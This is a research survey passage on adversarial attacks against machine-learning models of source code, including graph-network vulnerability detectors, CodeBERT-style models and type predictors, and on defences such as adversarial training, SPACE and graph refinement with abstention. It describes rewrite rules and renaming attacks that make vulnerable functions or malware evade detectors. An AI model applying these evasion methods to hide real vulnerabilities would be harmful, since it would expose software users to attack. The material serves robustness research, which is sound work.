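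Attackers who must get past a reviewer try to make the code look as if a developer wrote it, rather than keep the change small. Rath and colleagues showed their rules, with before-and-after examples, to ten people with programming experience, all of whom found the styles natural. Four said they would not write split conditions or convert `while` loops to `for` loops themselves. The participants saw isolated snippets and knew which rule had produced each one, so the study supports the claim that the styles are ordinary but doesn't test whether a reviewer would notice them in a real change.

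### Editing a graph through its source

Many attacks on general graph networks, such as models that classify users in a social network, keep the nodes fixed and add or remove edges. Bielik and Vechev say that this approach does not apply to code, where the edges "can not be added and removed arbitrarily". A parser and an analyser build a program graph from the source and rebuild it each time the source changes.

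In `read_at`, the LastRead edge between the two uses of `i` carries information about the faulty comparison to the unsafe array access in two steps of message passing. An attacker might want to delete that edge. The source has no such edge to delete, but copying the variable has a similar effect:

```c
char read_at(char *buf, unsigned len, unsigned i) {
    unsigned j = i;
    if (i > len)
        return 0;
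    return buf[j];
}
```

The function behaves as before, but the edge is gone because the array access now reads `j`. The new line also adds nodes for the declaration, with their syntax and token-order edges. A LastWrite edge now joins the `j` in `buf[j]` to its declaration, a ComputedFrom edge joins `j` to the `i` it copies, and a LastRead edge joins that `i` to the one in the test. Information about the comparison now takes four steps to reach the array access, so a network that runs eight steps can still use it.

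Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of this. They distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the numbers the model computes from them. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into features $x$. For software, $\varphi$ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker who knows which features to change cannot read off the program that has them. The attacker applies a sequence of edits $T$ to the program and gets

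$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ contains the side-effect features, which come from keeping the program valid. In the example, $\delta^*$ removes the LastRead edge, and the new nodes and edges make up $\eta$.

Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the model's score, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues compare them to projection. PGD projects a point back into the box by clipping each number separately, but no formula gives the nearest valid program, and the valid programs may form several disconnected regions of the feature space.

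They also prove that an edit in the problem space can succeed only if a successful change exists in feature space. A successful feature-space change guarantees a successful edit if the attacker can make every allowed feature change in a real object. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set every pixel independently, but programs generally do not. A program model that resisted every allowed change to its graph would therefore also resist every source edit, but it would be defending against many graphs that no program could have.

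Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an attack in the problem space should state:

| Constraint | Meaning for source code | Check on DAMP's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which edits the attacker can make automatically | One rename or one unused declaration |
| Preserved semantics | Which behaviour must stay the same | Both edits preserve all behaviour if the new name is free |
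| Plausibility | The code looks normal to a person who inspects it | `idx` would pass, while `scsqbhj` would look odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edit survives automatic clean-up | Removing unused variables deletes the declaration |

DAMP dates from the same period, and its designers did not aim to meet these criteria, but the criteria help locate its weak points. In response to the last criterion, Yefet and colleagues argue that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. That is true of code behind a complicated condition, but compilers can easily find an unused local variable.

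Attacks can still succeed under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, along with the code those pieces needed to run, using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The modified apps evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, and the attack took a few minutes per app on average. The detector was a linear classifier based on which components were present or absent, so the result is weak evidence of how hard a GNN would be to evade.

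### Rules with side conditions

Any list of 3,072 numbers becomes a valid 32×32 colour image once each value is clipped to between 0 and 255. A perturbed program must still parse, compile and behave as it did before. The last requirement is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can check it for every pair of programs. Pierazzi and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if they behave the same on every test in a given set. Most attacks on code models instead use rewriting rules that preserve behaviour as long as a side condition holds.

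Reordering a comparison shows why the side condition is needed. Changing `i > len` to `len < i` is safe, since reading either variable does not affect the other. Rath and colleagues give `f() < x` as a case where the same rule is unsafe, because `f()` might change `x`:

```c
int x = 5;
int f(void) { x = 0; return 3; }
```

Rewriting `f() < x` as `x > f()` can change the result if `f` modifies `x`. Suppose `x` is 5, `f` sets it to 0 and returns 3, and the compiler evaluates the left side first, which C permits but does not require. The first condition tests 3 < 0, which is false, and the second tests 5 > 3, which is true. The NATGVD attack does not reorder any condition that contains a function call or an assignment. This also rules out safe cases, such as a call that only returns a constant. The rules therefore cover only some of the equivalent programs, and a model that resists every edit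 they allow may still fail on one they exclude.

The table lists the main behaviour-preserving edits by what they change.

| Edit | Example | Change to the graph | Side condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `i` becomes `flag` | Node labels only | The new name does not clash with another |
| Add dead code | An unused `int upperhexdigits;` | New nodes with no effect on existing data flow | The new code never runs or has no side effects |
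| Reorder a comparison | `i > len` becomes `len < i` | Operator label and order of subtrees | No calls or assignments in the condition |
| Expand a compound assignment | `k += 3` becomes `k = k + 3` | A few syntax nodes | Evaluating the left side twice is harmless |
| Split an assignment | `v = (a + b) * c` becomes two steps with a temporary variable | Data flow through a new variable | The temporary has the right type |
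| Change the loop form | `for` becomes `while` | Loop node and some data flow | No `continue` skips the update that moved into the body |
| Negate a condition | The `if` and `else` bodies swap places | Extra syntax nodes and inverted control flow | Both bodies move whole |
| Split a condition | A test for "a or b" becomes two tests with the same body | Duplicated code, new control and data flow | The tests keep their order and the body runs at most once |

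Researchers also disagree on what counts as the same behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count inserting a print statement as a semantics-preserving edit, and in one of their examples, added logging changed code2seq's predicted name for a function from `indexOfTarget` to `search`. Printing an extra line changes the program's output, so a test that compares output would reject the edit. This hardly matters for a model that names functions, since the right name is the same with or without logging.

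Unlike an image, whose pixels can always be changed within a set bound, a program may have no allowed perturbations, because the rules for changing it depend on what its source contains. Depending on the detector, NATGVD's rules applied to 30.8% to 62.8% of the vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged correctly. The parser failed on 15% to 19% of those functions, and others had no loop, condition or assignment of the right kind.

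Every file that Rath and colleagues generated from the Devign dataset compiled, but that does not show that the rewrites preserved behaviour. Two of the researchers also compared 100 rewritten files with the originals by hand and found the behaviour unchanged. That is a small sample, given that at least 13,870 generated examples fooled one of the three detectors trained on the dataset. The rewrite rules are simple, so large numbers of errors seem unlikely, but any rewrite that accidentally repaired a vulnerability would count as a successful evasion.

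### How much the graph changes

Rath and colleagues chose rules that alter the graph's structure. They rejected variable renaming because it changes neither control flow nor data flow, and dead code because they assumed the defender can detect it. They also rejected terms such as `+(x*0)` because reviewers and code checkers would notice them.

They then compared NATGVD with three attacks that rename variables. MHM samples new names at random, guided by the model's probabilities. Greedy-Attack replaces the names that matter most to the prediction, and ALERT looks for natural-looking names with a genetic algorithm. The figures show the average increase after each attack:

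| Attack | Average degree in the code property graph | Lines of code | Halstead volume | Cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 0.004% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy-Attack | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ALERT | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| NATGVD | 10.9% | 100.1% | 118.3% | 133.4% |

A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it. Halstead volume estimates the information in a program from its operators and operands, and cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through it. The zeros for renaming are expected from its definition, and the 3% growth in lines probably comes from reformatting.

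The averages for NATGVD are surprisingly large for such small edits. Most single edits took fewer than 100 character changes, and reordering or negating a condition adds no new path. Rath and colleagues do not break the averages down by rule. In their run on UniXcoder, though, 178 functions yielded 1,881 versions with a single rule and 26,947 with several rules or several places. If the averages cover all versions, the more heavily edited ones dominate them, and condition splitting, which copies whole blocks, probably accounts for much of the added complexity.

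Even a small edit to a program can change the structure of its graph. In a seven-line function from the Devign data, negating a condition and swapping its two branches added two syntax nodes and lengthened the path between some existing nodes. In a short function, that may be enough to delay a message between those nodes by a step or more.

These measurements do not show that renaming is harmless to graph models. Rath and colleagues argue that it matters much less to systems that learn from structure, but they compare changes to the code, not whether those changes fool a model. The nodes in Devign's graphs carry vectors computed from the code's text, so a new name changes the network's input even though the edges stay the same. Yefet and colleagues attacked a GGNN, which also reads a graph, and renaming one local variable made it choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. A defence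 for program graphs therefore has to handle changes to both labels and structure, and one technique may not suit both.

### Edits that preserve only the answer

Image defences only require an altered picture to keep its label, and a slightly darker picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Researchers who attack code models often set a stricter requirement, that the altered program behave exactly like the original, because they have no easy way to check whether the correct answer is still the same.

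Type prediction allows more edits, because many changes to what a program computes don't change its types. Besides substituting numbers, Bielik and Vechev replace `"get"` with `"load"` and `true` with `false`, and add parameters to functions and arguments to calls. The correct types come from the TypeScript compiler, so in principle a researcher could check an edited program by running the compiler again. No comparable tool can reliably determine whether a rewritten function is still vulnerable.

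Leaving these edits out would hide a weakness. For example, a model could learn that 2 usually appears in arithmetic and 7 in a list of options. It would pass every test based on renaming and loop conversion but still predict wrong types for ordinary code. Developers change constants and add parameters all the time, and a type predictor inside an editor has to make new predictions after each change. Bielik and Vechev note that their own list of edits is far from exhaustive.

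In vulnerability detection, the attacker may also not need to preserve all of a function's behaviour, as the usual rules require. Changing `return 0` to `return 1` in `read_at` alters its behaviour for some inputs but leaves the out-of-bounds read in place. An attacker who writes a new function has no old behaviour to preserve and needs only a plausible function with a working vulnerability. Rath and colleagues count only rewrites that keep all of a function's behaviour, so their evasion rates do not cover this attacker.

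## The case for adversarial training over rewritten programs

Mądry and colleagues' objective trains a model against the worst input in an allowed set, and that set does not have to be a box of pixel values. If $\Delta(x)$ is the set of valid rewrites of a program $x$, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

On this view, the difficulty of perturbing a program graph lies entirely in the inner maximisation, the search for an edit that fools the model. An attack such as DAMP already returns a valid program, and a model can train on that program as it would on any other. For a graph model, the parser rebuilds the graph from the rewritten source, so the extra nodes and edges that an edit adds appear in training just as they would in an attack. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025),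 a survey of language models for code, calls adversarial training through data augmentation the primary defence emerging against rewritten code.

### Training on a finite set of programs

The attack on an image uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, but the training step only needs the gradient with respect to the weights, which are continuous in a code model too. Suppose the attacker may give the variable `i` in `read_at` one of four names, and the model's loss is 0.2 with `i`, 0.3 with `idx`, 0.1 with `tmp` and 1.5 with `flag`. The worst-case loss is 1.5. If the weights change by a small enough amount, `flag` is still the worst name, so the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient on the `flag` version:

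$$\nabla_\theta \max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta,x',y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*,y)$$

Here $x^*$ is the version of the program with the highest loss, so a small training step on it lowers the worst-case loss. This is a simple case of Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify training on PGD examples. With a finite set of programs, the argument requires only that the loss is differentiable in the weights and that one version has a strictly higher loss than the rest. If two versions tie for the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other.

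The harder condition in practice is that the search finds the worst version. If it returned `idx`, training would lower a loss of 0.3 and might leave the loss of 1.5 unchanged. The worst version also changes during training, so the trainer must keep repeating the search. For example, if one step cuts the loss on `flag` to 0.6 but raises the loss on `tmp` to 0.9, the next step has to use `tmp`.

Gao, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, develop a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against discrete edits to code and use it to motivate a simple training method. They report that this method improved the robustness of every model they evaluated by the widest margin, against both earlier attacks and a new one of their own. The new attack was significantly more effective than earlier ones, even on models that already had a defence, so robustness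 figures from the earlier attacks were too high for both defended and undefended models.

### Making the search affordable

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the attacker a list of transformations and allow any sequence of up to $k$ of them. If $Q^k$ is the set of these sequences, including the choice of any new names, the inner problem is

$$\max_{q\in Q^k} L(\theta, q(x), y)$$

An attacker with eight kinds of edit can form only 8 sequences of one edit, but 37,448 sequences of one to five edits, not counting the choice of names. Trying all 37,448 on each program in a training set of 20,000 would produce about 750 million rewritten programs in every pass over the data.

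Ramakrishnan and colleagues make training practical by limiting the attacker to one transformation per program and reusing their attack's two-step search, which first makes a structural edit that leaves holes in the program, then fills them using a gradient step. The edited program does not depend on the model's weights, so a trainer can prepare it once and reuse it, choosing only the names that fill the holes with the current model. They report that this training made code2seq and a plain sequence-to-sequence model, neither of which passes messages over a program graph, substantially more robust on both Java and Python.

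Training against stronger attacks seems to produce more robust models. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021) describes an attack that optimises both where to edit a program and what to insert there. It was 52% more effective than the previous best attack on a sequence-to-sequence model that summarises programs, and training with it also gave more robust models. The attack uses randomised smoothing only to make the attacker's loss easier to optimise, which is unrelated to the voting defence of the same name.

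For structural rules that don't involve choosing a name, a trainer might not need a gradient to find the worst rewrite. Rath and colleagues generated every single-rule version of 178 vulnerable functions in 30 seconds, about 11 versions per function. Running a detector on all 11 and training on the worst would solve the inner problem exactly for single edits, with about as many runs of the network as ten-step PGD needs on an image. No image defence can check every allowed perturbation this way. The advantage disappears quickly when edits are combined. Applying several rules or editing several places gave about 150 versions per function, and Rath and colleagues stopped at pairs of rules because the full set of combinations could be intractably large.

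Training on rewritten programs also makes mistakes in the rewriting rules more harmful. A rule that accidentally repaired the out-of-bounds read in `read_at` would inflate the evasion rate in testing. In training, it would also teach the model to flag safe code, because the repaired function would keep the label "vulnerable". The 2025 survey lists "provably correct" transformation engines among the pressing needs of adversarial training, along with scale and diversity.

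### Training code2vec against renamed variables

Yefet and colleagues tested adversarial training on code2vec, which is not a GNN. Each training program $x$ contributes two losses, one for the original and one for an altered version $x'$:

$$J(\theta,x,y) + J_{adv}(\theta,x',y)$$

A single step of DAMP's non-targeted search produces $x'$. Training took about three times as long as normal.

| Training of code2vec | F1 without attack | Renaming, any wrong answer | Renaming, answer `run` | Unused variable, any wrong answer | Unused variable, answer `run` |
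|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 6.0% | 51.5% | 22.8% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.8% | 94.5% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.6% | 68.9% | 31.1% | 56.6% |

Adversarial training raised robustness against a renamed variable from 6.0% to 68.8%, even though the two-round test attack, while still modest, was stronger than the one used in training. This is better than the image results would suggest, since image networks trained on single-step FGSM examples had no robustness against a multi-step attack. One reason may be that a single DAMP step can reach any name in the vocabulary, whereas a single step on an image follows a gradient that may soon change direction.

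Adversarial training also made the model harder to push towards a particular answer. Yefet and colleagues tested this with ten target labels. When they used renaming to try to make the model predict `mergeFrom`, the ordinary model resisted 10.4% of the time and the adversarially trained model 98.9%. After adversarial training, resistance was lowest for `init`, at 78.2%.

F1 is measured only on methods that the undefended model got right, so that model scores 100 by construction, and a retrained model gets no credit for correcting the old one's mistakes. Retraining without any defence also lowers the score. A copy of code2vec that Yefet and colleagues trained with a smaller vocabulary of 100,000 names scored 98.99. Adversarial training lowered the score by 5.02 points, so perhaps four of those points are due to the defence itself.

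Adversarial training worked much better against attacks that insert an unused variable than against attacks that rename an existing one. The inserted declaration always came at the end of the method, and a model can learn to give little weight to one variable that nothing else uses. Renaming corrupts names that are useful to the model. The difference matters for program graphs because an inserted declaration forms a small cluster of nodes with few links to the rest, while renaming a variable changes the starting state of every node where it occurs.

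Yefet and colleagues did not test defences on their two graph networks. Adversarial training would probably take more computation on these networks, because DAMP needed up to ten rounds to fool GNN-FiLM. Single-step training would miss many adversarial names, and ten steps would bring the computation close to that of PGD training on images. The GGNN might also be too small, since PGD training sometimes failed on small image networks and the GGNN has about 1.6 million parameters, compared with 350 million for code2vec.

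### Why fine-tuning did so much worse

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a model that has finished ordinary training and trains it for one more pass over the training set, using only the altered version of each program. This avoids training a new model from scratch, but it raised robustness to renaming only from 6.0% to 13.6% and lowered F1 by 15 points. Adding an unused variable also became more likely to make the model predict `run`. Yefet and colleagues call the result surprising and offer no explanation.

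One likely cause is that a single pass shows the model only one bad name per program. In the four-name example, the model might learn to handle `flag` just as `tmp` becomes the worst name. Adversarial training returns to each program many times and finds a new worst name as the weights change. The size of the vocabulary adds to the problem with a single pass, because a name's row in the embedding matrix changes only when the name appears in training, and one pass includes most rare names a few times at best.

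F1 probably dropped because the fine-tuning objective includes no loss on the original programs, so the model can drift away from what it learned before. Both explanations are guesses, but two small experiments could separate them. If more passes raised robustness, the single pass was the limitation, and if adding the loss on original programs restored F1, its absence caused the drop. Until someone runs these experiments, the safest reading is that a single pass can't patch an existing model, and that tripling the training compute is hard to avoid.

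### Perturbing the vector instead of the name

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid the search for names altogether. They consider the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues too complicated to be practical, and instead add a small change directly to the vectors that represent names. Their method, Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings (SPACE), works much like PGD. If $\delta_i$ is the change to identifier $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, each step computes

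$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta_i\|_F \le \epsilon}\Big(\delta_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_F}\Big)$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the straight-line length of the change across all its entries, so the set of allowed changes is a ball instead of a box.

SPACE adapts this to code with two restrictions. It changes only the vectors for identifiers, such as variable and function names, and not those for keywords or operators. In `read_at`, pushing the vector for `>` towards the one for `>=` would train the model to call a repaired function vulnerable. SPACE also applies the same change to every occurrence of an identifier, so the three uses of `i` still look like one variable.

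SPACE adds little to an ordinary training loop, because each backward pass gives both the gradient for the next perturbation and a gradient for the weights. The trainer averages the weight gradients over all the steps. The perturbation starts at zero, so the first step uses the original program. SPACE therefore trains on both clean and altered inputs, like Yefet and colleagues' adversarial training but unlike their fine-tuning.

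Li and colleagues tested SPACE on CodeBERT, which reads code as text, and on GraphCodeBERT, which also uses data flow. The table gives GraphCodeBERT's results for classifying functions as defective or not. The last three columns show how often each renaming attack flipped a correct answer, so lower is better.

| Training of GraphCodeBERT | Accuracy | MHM | Greedy-Attack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
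| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 71.89% | 76.95% |
| With rewritten copies of each program | 63.47% | 56.24% | 69.91% | 75.91% |
| Worst-case change to every token | 64.45% | 52.36% | 69.34% | 73.53% |
| Random change to identifiers | 65.08% | 50.27% | 65.81% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 61.01% | 65.89% |

SPACE cut the success rate of every attack by more than ten points and raised accuracy by two points. Random changes to identifiers did better than worst-case changes to every token, so respecting the structure of code helped more than searching for the worst case. Combining the two worked best. Adding real rewritten programs to the training set, without searching for those that fool the model, barely changed the attacks' success rates and slightly lowered accuracy. Plain augmentation is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training when the attacker can choose from thousands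 of names.

The model remained highly vulnerable after SPACE, with ALERT still flipping about two-thirds of its correct answers. The share of all functions that the model classified correctly both before and under attack rose from about 15% to about 23% with SPACE. The model's accuracy was 66% on a task with two possible answers, so many of its correct predictions were probably close calls, which are easy to flip.

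SPACE's perturbed vectors need not correspond to real names. In DAMP's worked example, `i` is at (0.2, 0.1), `idx` at (0.3, 0.1), `tmp` at (−0.5, 0.4) and `flag` at (0.9, −0.6). With a gradient of (2, −1) and a ball of radius 0.5 around `i`, the worst point is about (0.65, −0.12), where the linear estimate of the loss is 1.12 higher than at `i`. No name has that vector. The only other name inside the ball is `idx`, which raises the estimate by just 0.2. The attacker's best choice is `flag`, which raises it by 2.1 but lies 0.99 away, outside the ball.

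Training in this ball therefore uses a vector that no attacker can produce and leaves out the name that an attacker would pick. A radius of 1 would include `flag`, but also many more points that match no name, and a larger ball makes training more likely to erase differences that the model needs. Yefet and colleagues see a related problem for attackers who perturb a vector and then look for the nearest real name. Nothing guarantees that this name strengthens the attack, so they take the gradient with respect to a distribution over names.

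In GraphCodeBERT, a rename can also change the number of vectors, because the model splits long names into pieces and gives each piece its own vector. SPACE changes the vectors but not their number, so it cannot represent a rename from `i` to `upperhexdigits`, which would probably take several pieces. The GGNN and GNN-FiLM models avoid this problem because each variable node has one vector however long its name is.

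On a program graph, the equivalent of SPACE would add the same change to the starting state of every node for a given variable. It would not alter the edges, so it would not directly train the model on loop conversions or split conditions. Li and colleagues have some evidence that SPACE also helps with rewrites it does not directly train on. They rewrote the programs in a code search benchmark using the three transformations that had worked best for Ramakrishnan and colleagues. GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right program appears nearer the top of the results, fell from 71.3 to 64.7 with ordinary training, but only from 72.4 to 70.3 with SPACE. The rewrites were fixed and did not target any particular model, and one of the transformations renames identifiers, so this is a weaker test than ALERT.

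SPACE suggests that code models can become more robust without losing accuracy, whereas image models usually lose some. *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, partly supports this, reporting accuracy within 2.43% of the original models. Gains in robustness vary more. In Bielik and Vechev's tests on type prediction, adversarial training alone added only 0 to 7 points.

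### Training a graph-based detector on rewritten functions

The most direct evidence for program graphs comes from an experiment on ReGVD, a vulnerability detector that computes its node features with GraphCodeBERT and then passes messages over a graph. Rath and colleagues selected 400 vulnerable functions that ReGVD had correctly flagged and set aside 40 for testing. They used NATGVD's rules to rewrite the other 360, producing 24,835 versions, about 69 per function. They then added increasing shares of these versions to the training set and retrained the detector.

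Before retraining, 47.5% of the test functions evaded ReGVD. Adding 85% of the rewritten versions to the training set gave the best result, cutting the evasion rate to 7.5%. This increased the training set from 21,854 to 42,963 examples, and Rath and colleagues warn that preparing and training on so much data may require substantial resources.

Those rates correspond to 19 evasions out of 40 functions before adversarial training and 3 after. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the final rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. The 7.5% is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from several mixtures, all judged on the same 40 functions. The test functions came from the same two projects as the training data, QEMU and FFmpeg, and the attacker used the same rules as the trainer. The report later considers whether the gain holds under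 new rules.

This also does not quite follow the min-max objective, because Rath and colleagues generated the rewritten versions once, before retraining, and did not search for the worst version against the changing model. Li and colleagues found that adding rewritten programs without a search did almost nothing against renaming attacks. The outcomes probably differ because NATGVD has a short list of rules, so 69 versions per function include a large part of what its attacker can do, whereas any sample of names leaves thousands untried. Adversarial training may therefore handle structural rewriting more easily than renaming, at least when the defender knows the rules.

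The fall in ReGVD's evasion rate from 47.5% to 7.5% may partly reflect a greater tendency to label any function vulnerable. Every added example came from a vulnerable function and was labelled "vulnerable". If half of the original training set was vulnerable, the share after adding them would be about 75%. A detector trained on such data tends to label functions vulnerable more often, whatever it has learned about rewriting, and this alone would lower the evasion rate. A detector that flagged every function would have an evasion rate of zero. Rath and colleagues do not report how many safe functions the retrained ReGVD flags, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from real robustness. Adding equal numbers of rewritten safe functions would have kept the balance and would be a simple way to test this.

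Rath and colleagues' test of an ensemble shows that the concern is realistic. An ensemble combines several models because an edit that fools one may not fool the others. Theirs combined Devign, ReVeal (another graph-based detector) and ReGVD by majority vote. On 13,870 rewritten functions that fooled at least one of the three, they report an evasion rate of 16.88% for the ensemble, against 33.33% for Devign, 53.04% for ReVeal and 36.02% for ReGVD alone.

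The ensemble also raised 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone, and its precision was 6.6% lower. Rath and colleagues conclude that this many false alarms could be unacceptable in practice. The evasion rates may not be directly comparable, because the figures for single detectors count original functions and the 16.88% may count rewritten versions. If it does, an attacker who tries many versions of the same function would succeed more often than 16.88% of the time.

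Part of the ensemble's lower evasion rate therefore probably comes from flagging more code in general. To separate this from robustness, a test would have to set the thresholds of ReGVD, the retrained ReGVD and the ensemble so that all three flag the same share of safe functions, then compare how many vulnerable functions each one misses.

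## The case for showing the model less of the program

Bielik and Vechev argue that adversarial training does little for code models because the model still reads the whole program. The type predictors they tested read an entire file for each prediction, often hundreds of lines, which gives an attacker hundreds of places to edit. Renaming a variable also disrupts a code model far more than slightly brightening a pixel disrupts an image model. In their view, a defender has to reduce the number of places that can affect a prediction before adversarial training can work.

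The number of places to edit can't be the whole explanation, because an image attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and adversarial training still works there. The difference probably lies in the search. PGD follows a gradient over every pixel value at once, whereas Bielik and Vechev draw their edits at random, and random draws cover little of what an attacker can do to a long file. Bielik (2020) similarly argues in *Robust Models for Source Code* that shrinking the input reduces the search space and makes optimisation easier.

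Their running example is a short JavaScript function:

```js
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

The program converts a colour code such as `#ff8800` into a number and extracts the red part. A type predictor has to make 12 predictions for its names, constants and expressions. For example, `hex` is a string and `radix` is a number.

### Letting the model abstain

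Some of the 12 types are easy to predict. For example, the constant 16 is a number in any program. The type of the parameter `hex` is harder, because the model has to infer it from how the function uses it. Bielik and Vechev therefore add an "abstain" label to the model's possible types. They define a selection function $g(x) = 1 - p_{\text{abstain}}(x)$, and the model answers only if $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $h$. With $h = 0.9$, the model in their example predicts five of the 12 types and abstains on the parameter types.

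For a program whose correct label is $y$, the training loss is

$$-\log\big(p_y\, o + p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

The constant $o$ sets the reward for answering. Moving a small amount of probability from "abstain" to a type with a chance $c$ of being right lowers the expected loss only if $c\,o > 1$. At $o = 9$, a guess with a 12% chance of being right is worth making, at $o = 2$ the chance must exceed 50%, and at $o = 1$ answering never beats abstaining. Bielik and Vechev start with $o$ equal to the number of types and lower it gradually towards 1. If they started at 1, the model could reach zero loss by abstaining on everything.

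After `hex` is renamed to `color`, the model predicts the wrong type for `substring` with confidence 0.9, too high for it to abstain. Its confidence in the type of `parseInt` falls from 1.0 to 0.6, so it would abstain there, and abstaining counts as robust.

### Choosing which edges to keep

In Bielik and Vechev's illustration, the model can predict the type of the `parseInt` call from `parseInt(_, _)` alone, a call by that name with two arguments whose contents don't matter. Refinement, their term for finding such a reduced input representation, removes edges from the program graph so that messages from irrelevant nodes never reach the prediction.

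The refinement has to work on programs the model has never seen, so it is a set of edge kinds to keep rather than a list of particular edges. An edge's kind is its type together with the types of the two nodes it joins, such as "syntax edge from an identifier to a call". The rule doesn't use names, so an attacker can't bring back a removed edge by renaming a variable.

To choose the kinds, they first use gradients to score how much each node matters to a prediction. They then treat the graph as a network of pipes. Every node $v$ with a score $a_v$ above a threshold sends $\lfloor 100\,a_v \rfloor$ units of flow, and all of it has to reach the node where the model makes its prediction. An integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables, finds the cheapest set of pipes:

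$$\min \sum_{q} \text{cost}_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le f_{st} \le \text{cost}_{\phi(s,t)}, \qquad r_v + \sum_{s} f_{sv} = \sum_{t} f_{vt}$$

Here $f_{st}$ is the flow along the edge from $s$ to $t$, $\phi(s,t)$ is the kind of that edge, and $\text{cost}_q$ is the capacity of every edge of kind $q$. The number $r_v$ is the flow that node $v$ sends, and is negative at the prediction node, which absorbs all the flow. Any kind of edge with zero capacity disappears from every graph. The optimisation covers all training samples together, and capacity added for one sample is available to the others without adding to the total, so the solution tends to reuse a few kinds of edge.

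In a simplified graph that has only upward syntax edges, suppose the model predicts the type of the `parseInt` call at the call's own node. Suppose also that the name `parseInt` scores 0.7 and every other node outside the prediction node falls below the threshold. The name sends 70 units, and the cheapest route is the single edge from the name to the call. The solution therefore keeps syntax edges from identifiers to calls and removes the rest:

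| Edge | Kind (all syntax edges) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `parseInt` to the outer call | identifier to call | Kept |
| `radix` to the outer call | identifier to call | Kept |
| `hex.substring(1)` to the outer call | call to call | Removed |
| `1` to the inner call | number to call | Removed |
| `hex` to `hex.substring` | identifier to property access | Removed |

Renaming `hex` now has no effect on this prediction. The edge from `radix` stays despite its low score because it is the same kind as the edge the model needs. Bielik and Vechev's worked example also keeps one unnecessary edge for this reason. The attacker can use that kind of edge too, because one of the listed edits adds an argument to a call. For example, `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix, tmp)` would connect a new name of the attacker's choice directly to the prediction node.

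Gradient scores also show what the current model uses, which may differ from what the answer depends on. If an ordinary model relies on the name `hex`, the refinement will keep a path from `hex`. Bielik and Vechev therefore alternate between refining the graph and training adversarially on the smaller graph, until it stops shrinking. Adversarial training makes the model rely less on names that an attacker can change, so the next refinement can remove more edges.

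### Training further models on what is left

A model that predicts only when it is confident leaves many types unpredicted. Bielik and Vechev remove the samples it has predicted, write its predictions into the program as annotations, and train another model on the remaining samples. Once the first model has predicted that `parseInt(...)` is a number, the second can learn that `v` has the same type as the right-hand side of its assignment. Each model also learns its own refinement. The first can ignore both arguments of `parseInt`, but a model that predicts the type of the second argument needs `parseInt(_, radix)`.

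A drawback of the sequence is that later models depend on earlier answers. If an edit makes the first model abstain on `parseInt`, that model still counts as robust by definition, but the second model loses the annotation it would have used for `v`.

### Results on type prediction

Bielik and Vechev tested five architectures on JavaScript and TypeScript. Two of them, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and DeepTyper, read the program as a sequence of syntax-tree nodes, although DeepTyper also links variables that have the same name. The other three are GNNs, namely the GGNN, a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph transformer (GNT). The refinement applies only to GNNs. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered programs, then robustness, in percent:

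| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training alone | Full method, no abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 / 44.9 | 87.5 / 51.9 | – |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 / 52.4 | 87.1 / 55.1 | – |
| GCN | 82.6 / 49.1 | 81.9 / 49.3 | – |
| GNT | 89.3 / 47.4 | 88.3 / 50.0 | 86.6 / 62.3 |
| GGNN | 86.7 / 52.1 | 86.1 / 57.9 | 87.7 / 67.0 |

Adversarial training alone did not improve the GCN's robustness, which varied by about three points between runs, but it added 5.8 points to the GGNN's. The full method added another 9.1 points for the GGNN and raised its accuracy slightly. To get a model that answers every question, the sequence of cautious models was trained first, followed by one last model for everything the others had declined.

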